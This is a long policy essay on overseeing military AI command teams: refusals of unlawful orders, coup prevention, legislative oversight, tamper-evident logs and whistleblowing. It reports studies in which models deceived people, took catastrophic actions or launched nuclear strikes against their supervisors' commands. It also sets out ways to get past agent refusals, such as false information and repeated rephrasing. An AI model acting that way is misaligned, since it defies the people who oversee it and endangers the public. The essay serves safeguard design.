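The constitution's absolute rules limit what Claude itself does and do not tell it to stop other people by any available means. Claude may object and decline to take part, but Anthropic does not want it to lie, sabotage work or try to escape human correction. Anthropic also asks it, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. A Claude model on Thompson's helicopter could therefore have refused to help with the killing and said why, but it could have called a congressman only if somebody had set up that channel in advance.

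OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on rules. The versions published in late 2025 rule out using OpenAI's models for crimes against humanity, war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance, or for undermining human autonomy or eroding civic participation. The models must also not take illegal actions. These rules would forbid much of what a coup requires, but OpenAI addresses seizures of power less directly than Anthropic does and does not develop the argument about replacing human followers. It also tells its models not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative, for example through whistleblowing.

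Neither document settles what a military model would do. Anthropic limits its constitution to its mainline, general-access Claude models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a model trained for a defence ministry could fall outside it without contradicting anything Anthropic has published. OpenAI says its highest principles guide all deployments of its models, which would include military ones, but does not explain how they apply to a commander's order in wartime. The invented ministry should therefore ask its supplier which rules the model it is buying was trained to follow, and have an outside auditor check the answer.

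### Lipsky's two alignment problems

Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, has criticised Anthropic's approach from a soldier's point of view. According to Lebanon24's Arabic summary of his War on the Rocks article, he considers AI the greatest challenge to American civil-military relations since the nuclear bomb. He argues that a country whose armed forces use AI to manage violence faces a "double alignment problem", because it must keep those forces aligned with the state and also keep the AI aligned with human goals and values.

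Lipsky thinks the problems of controlling armies and controlling AI systems have much in common. Both can do great harm to the society they serve, need some independence to do their jobs, and are hard for outsiders to monitor. People also judge both largely by how they perform in training, which may be a poor guide to how they will behave in war.

He compares Claude's constitution with that of the United States and finds that it consists largely of values and principles. It lacks the American Constitution's strict rules and division of powers, which determine who may decide what. This criticism is partly fair. Anthropic does set some absolute rules, but an agent that receives contradictory orders from a president and a court needs to know which has authority over the matter, and it may not be able to work that out from a general commitment to legitimacy. But no company could specify who has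 authority over each matter in every country that uses its models.

Lipsky also argues that a model cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, however well it reasons, so officers should still make the decisions that require human judgement. He adds that keeping a person in the loop is not enough if that person cannot understand the system or spot its mistakes.

He offers the Pentagon two options. It could write operating instructions that reflect the Constitution, the law and military policy, and build them into the AI systems the forces use. More ambitiously, military experts and AI companies could write a separate framework of behaviour for military models and use it in training.

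Operating instructions are cheaper and easier to update than a framework used in training when the rules of engagement change. But the invented unit's engineers could rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, so these would do little to restrain the director. A framework used in training is harder to remove, though further training can still weaken it. The ministry could use both, training the model to refuse to attack the country's own institutions and putting the rules for a particular operation in the instructions. If only officers and companies wrote the framework, the legislature would have no part in deciding whom the armed forces obey. Legislators should at least have to approve the part that covers action inside the country.

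### Would the refusals work?

The argument for having AI agents refuse unlawful orders is that a leader who wants to break the law would again need human followers. If the agents refuse a director's order to break into the election commission, the director has to find people who will do it, and some of them may refuse or tell somebody. For this to work, the agents must recognise unlawful orders, have true information, resist persuasion, and still carry out the lawful orders that make up nearly all of their work.

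Unlawful orders are easiest to recognise in the flagrant cases for which the soldier's duty to refuse exists. An order to shoot prisoners is a crime almost anywhere, and a current model could easily identify it as one. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes the law of targeting as relatively well defined, though demanding. Orders involving emergency powers or surveillance are harder to judge because lawyers disagree about the law and some of the relevant legal opinions are secret. In August 2002 the US Justice Department secretly advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, and in 2004 it withdrew its main opinion on torture. An agent that accepted the government's lawyers as the final authority would have gone along with the waterboarding, while one that read the statute for itself might have refused. Someone has to decide in advance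 whose reading of the law counts, and a court's should count for more than that of lawyers whom the head of government can dismiss.

Some dangerous orders may also be lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions which are harmless when people do them may become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A clerk who reads a legislator's public posts does nothing wrong, but several thousand agents that read everything citizens have published and rank every citizen by loyalty give the government a tool for repression. The paper adds that many legal rules depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine. An agent may have to infer the director's intent, which the director can lie about.

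Giving an agent false information is probably the easiest way to get around its refusal. Soldiers can be deceived too, and some of the Russians whom Ukraine captured in 2022 said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise. But a soldier who crosses a border can usually see that something is wrong, while an agent sees little except the data its operators provide. The director could tell the agents that the election commission's computers were a practice copy, or give each agent a task too small to reveal the plan. As a partial remedy, an official outside the unit could keep a signed list of protected domestic networks, and the agents' software could block access to those networks without separate approval. The agents would then not need to work out for themselves what they were attacking.

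Persuasion is a more serious problem with AI than with people because a plotter can start again. A colonel who has refused to join a coup remembers the conversation and may report it. An AI agent restarted without its memory does not know that it has already refused. If each phrasing of an unlawful request has an independent 1% chance of success, a director who tries 200 phrasings has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Auditors also benefit from restarting a model, so the ministry should let them do it freely but limit the unit's ability to do so. Reporting every refusal to the legislative committee's inspector, as with orders refused by the approval panel, would leave the director only a few attempts.

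Wrongful refusals would be much more common than rightful ones, because most orders are lawful. If a unit's agents take 20,000 actions a day and wrongly refuse 1% of them, its two lawyers would receive 200 cases a day, and each would have less than five minutes per case in an eight-hour day. Staff would soon ask the supplier for a model that refused less, and the new model might also lack some of the rightful refusals. At a rate of 0.1%, the lawyers would receive 20 cases a day and could read them properly. This is a good reason to have agents refuse only manifestly illegal orders and orders against a short list of domestic targets, and to let them raise questions about the rest.

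### Evidence from tests

Experiments on military decisions give some reason to doubt that models will follow instructions reliably, though they do not directly test whether models would help someone seize power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two of these experiments. In the earlier one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models make decisions for imaginary countries, with options from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Violent or nuclear choices were rare, but most of the models sometimes made them.

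Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. Some of the models deceived people or took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. A ministry that tested only whether models refuse unlawful orders would miss this kind of disobedience, in which a model uses force that it was forbidden to use. The models are old by late 2026 standards and the situations were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would do the same.

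A study in Nature by Köbis and colleagues (2025) compares machines with human followers more directly. Participants could earn more money by having an agent, either another person or an AI model, misreport a die roll. When told outright to cheat, the models complied far more often than the human agents did. Lying about a die roll is a minor offence, and a model might be less willing to help with a coup. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI agents will refuse wrongful orders as readily as the staff they replace, unless their developers train them to.

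To measure whether a model refuses to help with power grabs, an evaluator could write several hundred pairs of orders that differ in a single fact. In one pair, the agents are ordered to search the election commission's computers for foreign hackers, either with the commission's written consent or without it. A good model would carry out the first order and refuse the second. Both halves need to be scored, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unlawful half. Even a model that refused all 300 unlawful orders in a test might still comply with about 1% of similar orders, which was enough for the persistent director to succeed.

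The evaluator would also need to test the exact version the ministry uses, with its standing instructions and tools. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for such verification before a government entrusts agents with its power, including a check that the agents obey the law when someone instructs them not to.

### When president, court and legislature disagree

Refusal is hardest to design for a crisis in which parts of civilian authority give conflicting orders, as happened in Russia in 1993. On 21 September President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament by decree, although the constitution then in force did not allow it. The Constitutional Court ruled against him that night, and the parliament voted to replace him with his vice-president. Yeltsin argued that voters had backed him in an April referendum, whereas they had elected the parliament under the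 Soviet system. On 3 October armed supporters of the parliament attacked the city hall and the television centre, and Yeltsin ordered the army to act. According to his memoirs, his defence minister asked for the order in writing. On 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building. Well over a hundred people died in the two days of fighting.

A system that put the law first would probably have sided with the court and refused to fire. Many people in Russia and abroad thought at the time that Yeltsin was defending democracy, so a system with broader values might have been persuaded to help him. An obedient system would have fired without asking for a written order.

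Suppose the invented democracy has a similar crisis. At 8 pm the president declares an emergency because of riots, and orders the unit to shut down the capital's mobile phone network and fly armed drones over the parliament. At 9 pm the constitutional court suspends the decree until a hearing the next morning. At 9:30 pm the legislators who have reached the chamber vote to remove the president, and their speaker orders the agents to cut off the presidential guard's radios.

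Agents that put the law first should refuse the president's order once they know of the court's ruling. They should also refuse the speaker's, because a legislature can make laws and remove a president but has no right to command military operations. The court's ruling is the easiest to follow because it only requires the agents not to act. But the agents could have shut down the phone network at 8.01 pm, long before the court ruled. If they had to wait several hours before any action against domestic institutions or networks, and the unit could not waive the delay, the court would have time to rule.

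The agents could refuse the president's order outright, or pause and refer it to someone else. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the order is unlawful. Obeying an unlawful order does 100 units of harm, and refusing a lawful one does 40. A pause does 6 units of harm if the order is lawful and none if it is unlawful. After the pause, a court decides correctly nine times out of ten.

| Response | Expected harm |
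|---|---|
| Obey at once | 50 |
| Refuse outright | 20 |
| Pause and refer the order to the court | 10 |
| Pause and refer it to an official who always backs the president | 53 |

The court's figure is made up of 3 units for the delay, 5 for the chance that it approves an unlawful order and 2 for the chance that it blocks a lawful one. If the chance of illegality were only 10%, obeying at once would do as much expected harm as referring the order to the court (10 units), so agents that paused over every slight doubt would do more harm than good.

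The last row of the table matters most in practice, because referring an order to the wrong person is worse than having no safeguard. Soldiers normally refer doubts to a superior, but here every superior answers to the president. The five-member approval panel has the same weakness. It was a sensible check on the director, but four of its members work for the executive branch, and four votes are enough to approve anything. Orders against the country's own institutions should therefore go to a judge or need the consent of the member the legislative committee chose.

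Referral also depends on the agents being able to tell that a ruling is real. The court could sign its orders with a cryptographic key that the defence ministry does not hold, and the agents could check the signature. An order to stop should need less proof than an order to start, since a forged order to stop usually causes less harm.

Pausing all the agents until a court rules could be disastrous, because a foreign enemy could attack while hospital networks and the power grid were undefended. The ministry needs to define a safe state in advance. In that state, the agents would keep repairing and defending domestic networks, the drones would land, and nobody could start a new operation inside the country until the court ruled. This arrangement fails if the president has already filled the court with allies, and no rule for the agents can make up for the lack of independent judges.

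### Is a refusing machine insubordinate?

A machine that refuses only unlawful orders is no more insubordinate than a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners, though an officer could object that any machine that refuses orders is defying civilian control. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, notes that they base the proposal on the ordinary law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. An employee who breaks the law for an employer remains accountable for it, partly so that employers cannot profit from harms they impose on outsiders.

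This reply does not fully answer a second part of the objection. A soldier who refuses an order decides as a citizen and answers for it to a court-martial. An AI system refuses because someone trained it to, and that person may be a company engineer unknown to voters. If the system must refuse unlawful orders, whoever decides how it interprets "unlawful" gains influence over every operation that uses it. A supplier could present a political preference or a secret loyalty as a legal objection.

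A military AI that obeys every order gives power to whoever commands it. A government that removes the AI's refusals must therefore trust every future head of government and every future director. An elected legislature has a stronger claim than a company or a general to decide which orders the AI should refuse. It could pass a short public list of acts that no military AI may carry out inside the country, such as interfering with an election, detaining legislators or disabling a court. The supplier would train the model to follow the list, and outside auditors would test whether it does. If a majority of legislators supports a president's plan to do something on the list, they may soon change the list, but the change would have to be made in public before the government acted.

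The government also needs a way to get past a mistaken refusal. The refusal is no safeguard if the director can override it without anyone else's approval, but if nobody can override it, the agents have a veto over elected officials. One answer is to let the government give the task to people instead. If the agents refuse to shut down the phone network, the minister can still order human technicians to do it, and they will decide whether the order is lawful and answer for their choice. This works only while the state employs enough people who can do the job. Without them, every refusal becomes a veto, and officials will have a much stronger argument for removing the agents' ability to refuse.

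Torges expects military leaders to willingly adopt safeguards against hackers and malfunctioning systems, because these protect a commander's control. Refusing unlawful orders limits that control, and the commander usually has to agree to this limit. The best time to require it is before a government buys the system, when no particular leader knows which of their orders it might refuse.

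## Oversight of secret programmes by legislatures and inspectors

Several safeguards for the invented unit depend on the legislative committee and its inspector, who would receive reports of refused orders. But the committee knows little about the unit beyond what the director tells it in four closed sessions a year. In the 1980s, a few White House officials supplied a rebel army for about two years while assuring the US Congress that they were not.

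### The Iran-Contra affair

In the early 1980s the CIA armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress responded with a series of restrictions called the Boland amendments. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the defence department from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The strictest, in October 1984, barred them and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations there, even indirectly.

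President Reagan still wanted the Contras to survive, so the work moved to the staff of the National Security Council, a small White House office that mainly gives advice. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on that staff, arranged weapons, flights and military advice for the rebels. He worked under two successive national security advisers, Robert McFarlane and John Poindexter, and used private companies run by a retired general and a businessman. The companies had their own aircraft, a ship, an airfield and Swiss bank accounts.

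Congress had not approved any of the money for the Contras. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, and Taiwan and private donors gave smaller sums. The United States was also secretly selling missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon, and about $3.8 million of the profit went to the Contras.

In 1985, when legislators asked about press reports on North, McFarlane assured them in writing that the National Security Council staff was obeying the law. In August 1986 members of the House intelligence committee questioned North in person, and he later admitted under oath that he had misled them. The lawyer for the White House's own oversight board concluded in 1985 that the Boland restrictions did not cover the council's staff. His inquiry into North's activities consisted largely of short conversations with North and a lawyer for the council.

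The affair became public because of events abroad. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured the one survivor, Eugene Hasenfus. A month later a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran. As the attorney general began an inquiry, North shredded and altered papers, and Poindexter tore up a document in which Reagan had retroactively approved an arms shipment. The two men also deleted thousands of electronic messages, but investigators recovered many from backup tapes that neither man controlled.

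North and Poindexter defied only part of the civilian authority over them, deceiving Congress while they served the president, or thought they did. Reagan supported the Contras and approved the arms sales to Iran, although Poindexter testified that he never told Reagan where the profits went.

### Teams that need little money and few people

Congress had relied mainly on its power to refuse money. This worked against the CIA, which needed a new appropriation every year, but not against a small staff with outside donors. North testified that William Casey, the CIA director, had wanted a permanent "off-the-shelf" organisation that could pay for its own covert operations. Casey died in May 1987, two months before North testified, so the claim rests on North's word.

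An AI command team could come closer to this idea than North did. North needed pilots, arms brokers and foreign treasuries, any of which could have exposed him. The invented unit's agents need only electricity and computers the ministry already owns. If the committee cut the unit's budget, the agents could keep working until somebody disconnected them. Agents that can break into networks might also steal money or computing time. A budget vote should therefore control the unit's permission to operate as well as its salaries, so that its weekly authority cannot be renewed once its funding ends.

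The link between money and oversight can also weaken lawfully. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by simple majority. The Pentagon argued that the procedure suits large, one-time investments. House appropriators called the wider funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Unlike a Saudi gift, this money would still need a vote in Congress, but computers bought with one vote can run for years without another. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the package appeared to have reached a dead end by early December.

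### American rules for secret programmes

In American law a covert action is an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each one by issuing a finding. After Iran-Contra, Congress tightened the rules in 1991. A finding must now be in writing and cannot approve something that has already happened. If the president has to decide in an emergency, the written finding must follow within 48 hours. The rules apply to every part of the government, including the National Security Council's staff. A finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute, and covert action may not aim to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

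The president normally has to report a finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may instead tell only eight people: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to the full committees or explain why the restriction is still essential. The law also allows late notice if the president gives reasons.

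Telling a few leaders about a secret programme may not achieve much. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators briefed on a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* in December 2005. A senator who was told that a team was running several thousand AI agents would probably need technical help even more than Rockefeller did.

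Most of the invented unit's work would not count as covert action in the United States, because the definition excludes traditional military activities. A 2018 law classes secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities. The defence secretary must instead notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Special access programmes have tighter secrecy than ordinary classified work, and the committees normally get 30 days' notice before one starts. But the secretary can waive the usual reports and tell only a few senior members.

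These rules assume it is clear where one operation ends and the next begins. A unit whose agents take 20,000 actions a day could describe a year's work as one operation and send the committee one notice. A useful notice would state the operation's limits, such as which networks the agents may enter and until what date, and the committee would get a new notice whenever those limits changed.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct from inside government departments, have more time than legislators. Congress strengthened the CIA's inspector general after Iran-Contra by requiring presidential appointment and Senate confirmation. But inspectors also depend on the people they inspect. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress.

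### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House votes on its own members. The committee oversees the main intelligence agencies, but it usually cannot examine ongoing operations. Ministers can withhold sensitive information, and the prime minister can remove material from its reports.

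These limits have affected its work. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the officers it needed. In October 2019 it gave the prime minister a report on Russian activity, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. The committee has also complained that its staff depend on the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees.

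American committees have more staff and can threaten to withhold money. But Britain also has judicial commissioners, serving or retired senior judges who must approve many of the warrants that ministers sign for interception and hacking. In urgent cases, a commissioner reviews the warrant within three working days after it is issued. The commissioners' inspectors examine how the agencies use these powers.

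The invented democracy could combine the two systems. A judge with technical inspectors could approve and check the unit's most intrusive work, which legislators have no time to follow. The committee could control the budget and question the minister about policy. The judge and the committee would both need sources of information other than the director, because North's answers misled the House committee in 1986.

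### Five kinds of record

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share information about what their systems can do, who uses them and for what, how much computing power each use takes, and how developers have told the systems to behave. Projects that cannot publish something for security reasons should still show it to officials, expert bodies and legislators from all the major parties. Independent auditors would check that the information was accurate and the redactions justified.

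The table applies these proposals to the invented unit and names somebody outside it who could check each record.

| Record | A question it could answer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Can the agents now break into systems that defeated last year's version? | Independent testers |
| Access | Has the director removed a deputy's credentials? | The official who issues credentials |
| Computing use | Is the unit running something it has not declared? | The police who guard the data centre and can read its electricity meter |
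| Orders and actions | Did the agents leave the power grid when the minister told them to? | The inspectorate's copy of network traffic |
| Changes to the model and its instructions | Has somebody told the agents to put the director first? | The official who keeps the fingerprints |

Some of these checks are weak on their own. Suppose the unit runs 4,000 agents and inspectors can use the meter to estimate its computing use to within 5%. The forty agents that the director left in the power grid account for only 1%, so the meter would not reveal them. It would be much more likely to reveal a secret effort to retrain the model, which might occupy a third of the machines for weeks. The network copy could reveal the forty agents, but not training that took place entirely inside the data centre.

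Secret government versions of a model resemble the systems that AI companies use internally and never sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies restrict who can use such systems and describe each system's abilities and safety measures before its first internal use. Companies would share these descriptions with some government agencies. A technical team within the company would monitor the systems, and an internal board would supervise decisions to deploy them. For a command team, at least the board should be outside the team, because otherwise the director could choose its members.

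### Logs that the team cannot alter

A log that the unit keeps on its own computers is useful for finding faults, but a dishonest director could edit it. The inspectorate should therefore receive each entry as the unit creates it. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, made with the same kind of hash function that fingerprints the model. If an engineer later changes the entry for 3 March, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The engineer could recalculate all the later fingerprints, but the latest would then differ from the copy that the inspectorate, the committee and a court each received within a minute of its creation.

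This method reveals later changes to the log, but it cannot show that entries were true when written or that every order was recorded. To prevent omissions, the inspectorate's log server could return a signed receipt for each order, and a network gateway outside the unit could block any outgoing traffic without one. A director would then have to get past both the log and the gateway to give agents a secret order. If the log server failed during an attack, defensive work could continue for a few hours with a local log, which the inspectorate would collect afterwards.

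Overseers also need computers that the agency they are investigating does not control. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's treatment of detainees, they read the agency's documents in a CIA building on a CIA network. They had security clearances and a legal right to be there, but the agency controlled both the building and the network. The committee's chair later said that hundreds of documents had disappeared from the network in 2010. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly gained access to the part reserved for the Senate staff.

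The log would also be too long for analysts to read in full. At 20,000 actions a day, the unit would create 1.8 million entries in the 90 days between committee sessions. If three analysts each read 200 entries a day for 60 working days, they would cover 36,000, or 2%. Software would have to choose most of what they read, and it should use a model from a different developer. The analysts should read the original entries it selects, because summaries can lose important evidence, as happened in Anthropic's audit of sabotaging models.

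The inspectorate would need at least one person who has broken into networks professionally, another who has run large computer systems, and a lawyer who knows the rules on domestic operations. Such people are scarce, and the unit will want to hire them too. The unit could lend its own experts to the inspectorate, but an engineer who expects to return to the unit in a year has good reason not to embarrass its director. The inspectorate should therefore match the unit's pay and offer its own long-term careers.

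### Insiders who report wrongdoing

Records show what people did more reliably than why they did it. A log might show that agents stayed in the power grid for three weeks after an order to withdraw, while an engineer could reveal that the director told everyone to call it a software fault. Insiders exposed several of the abuses described earlier. Sergeant Franks, for example, reported the false accounts of air strikes in Vietnam.

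Under a 1998 American law, intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president for help in the 2020 election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence followed legal advice and did not forward it on time. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they demanded to see it. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

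The complaint reached Congress because two officials knew about it and one was willing to disclose it. Members of the hypothetical unit should be able to send a complaint to the inspector and the committee at the same time, so that nobody has to forward it.

The law protects people who report wrongdoing less well in a small team because it is easier to guess who reported. If only the director and three engineers know about a deception, the director has three suspects, whereas a reporter would be much harder to identify if 300 people knew. The law may forbid the director to dismiss an engineer for reporting, but retaliation through dull assignments or hostile colleagues is harder to prevent or prove. Secrecy makes this worse because an engineer with a highly classified job may struggle to explain it to another employer or consult a private lawyer.

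The inspector could conceal who has made a report by holding a mandatory half-hour private interview with every member of the unit each month, so that meeting the inspector would not single anyone out. The inspector should also wait before acting on a report, unless the danger is immediate, and look for a record that could plausibly have prompted the investigation instead. People who leave the unit should have exit interviews and keep the right to report. These measures would not help if all three engineers supported the director.

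Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also report, by automatically alerting independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution would allow Claude models to do this if the legislature had authorised the reporting channel. AI agents have no careers to protect, and thousands of them could watch at once. But AI reporting should supplement human reporters, because the unit's engineers might find out what triggers an alert and rephrase the request, and an inspector who received many false alerts would soon stop paying attention to them.

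### How quickly a team should report an accident

Insiders and logs help overseers discover what a team is hiding, but a team may report too late even if it is hiding nothing. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

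A company may have good reasons to wait, such as finding out which agent was responsible and what it saw, or avoiding a false alarm that can waste a government's time. But the affected government cannot protect its systems or warn its citizens until it knows. The invented unit's agents would take another 200,000 actions in 10 days and 800,000 in 40 days, possibly with the same fault.

Reporting in stages reduces this conflict. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, important organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. The early warning can be brief and may turn out to be wrong. Australia also sets short deadlines, including 12 hours for the most serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. But the infrastructure's operator must make the report, and it may not know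 that somebody else's AI agent has been in its systems.

For the invented unit, the 24-hour deadline for telling the inspector should start when a person or a monitoring system first flags possible unauthorised access. If it started only when the director decided that an incident had occurred, the director could delay the decision. The deadline should apply even when the network belongs to another country. Telling that country might expose a lawful secret operation, so the minister should decide whether to tell it, and the inspector should record the decision.

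### American rules in December 2026

The main published American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it could apply to the invented unit's drones but not to its network agents. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

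The public has found it hard to tell what the reviews achieve. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). People also disagree about which systems the rules should cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software chain that leads from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring far more of a command team's work under review.

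In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can still judge only the 2023 version. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews of the directive and calls for a classified annex. It defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which is a useful limit on obedience. But it sends several reports to the president's advisers, including notices of exceptions for companies that break its policies, and creates no new reports to Congress.

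Congress has written some reporting duties into its annual defence authorisation acts. The act passed in December 2023 requires the department to tell the defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the next year's act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons. A third provision appears to have become law with the act of December 2025. According to ETO AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, it requires the department to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the waiver's rationale and expected duration. Congress can learn of a decision through these reports, but it would usually need a new law or a budget cut to reverse it.

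The bill for fiscal year 2027 might go further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and to allow human operators to intervene or shut them down. Its version would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not agreed on a final text by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and negotiations continued later that month.

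The department has changed policies that the public cannot read. A Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described a targeting doctrine that the department revised in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes future AI systems that would start actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements may be accurate, because the Pentagon's reply is about its current systems.

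The department's new drone headquarters may also need legislation. Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and two officials who report directly to him are setting it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that a new command of this type requires authorisation by law. In a memo of 30 November, the officials plan talks with Congress by the end of December, but add that if no legislation follows, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This differs from Iran-Contra because Hegseth announced the project publicly and the delegation may be lawful. But a legislature that wants a say in such a command should settle the matter before the command is working, because the command will be much harder to change afterwards.

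### Offices that check the military

Several offices that would examine a command team have become weaker since 2025. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half, arguing that it duplicated other work. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee, however, wants it to test AI weapons against realistic enemies.

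Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force in February 2025 and said he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks. A month earlier Trump had fired about 17 inspectors general, including the defence department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The notice requirement can therefore delay a removal and force a public explanation, but it can't protect an inspector the president is determined to replace.

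That September Hegseth also announced that the military's complaint system would no longer take anonymous complaints. He argued that frivolous accusations and slow investigations had ruined good officers' careers. This does happen, and shorter deadlines for investigators would help. But ending anonymity is especially harmful in a small unit, where people who complain are already easier to identify because there are so few possible sources.

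Deadlines also put pressure on independent testing. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board, created in January 2026, that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules unless a statute imposes them. The strategy that created the board also requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the June memorandum for requiring reliable and controllable AI without naming an office responsible for this or directing money to it. The memorandum does order several agencies to write common testing methods within 120 days, but these will be of little use without people to carry them out.

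A new rule for software teams shows that the department can require good records of AI use. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write software have had to record which models, versions and important datasets they used since 8 September. A person must approve AI-written changes to security-critical functions, and approved AI services must let designated officials audit their use. The rule covers software development, so it would not require records of a command team's orders. A similar rule for operations would give inspectors much of what they need.

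Congress could also learn about a team from the companies that supply it. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* notes that in late 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work, and to coordinate with the White House on those requests. Companies may still answer them, but a supplier that had noticed a secret unit misusing its AI model would have to tell the White House about Congress's request before it could comfortably reply.

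### The case for secrecy and speed

Defence officials have serious arguments for lighter oversight. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used military AI with little regard for human oversight. The revised targeting doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the rush but agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed.

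Delays can also kill people, because a base that waits six months for permission to use a counter-drone system goes without that protection in the meantime. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement in which the Pentagon instructs approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally finish legal reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. Officials who deny a request must document why. This discourages thoughtless refusals, but it may also lead officials to approve requests too easily. Requiring a short written reason for approvals as well would correct this with little extra work.

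These arguments apply mainly to requiring permission beforehand. Requiring three people to approve an operation can delay it, but the agents lose almost no time when an inspector receives a copy of the log and reads it later. Officials who need speed can therefore ask for broader permissions in advance and accept closer inspection afterwards. Orders such as a drone strike on the capital still need to be approved one at a time.

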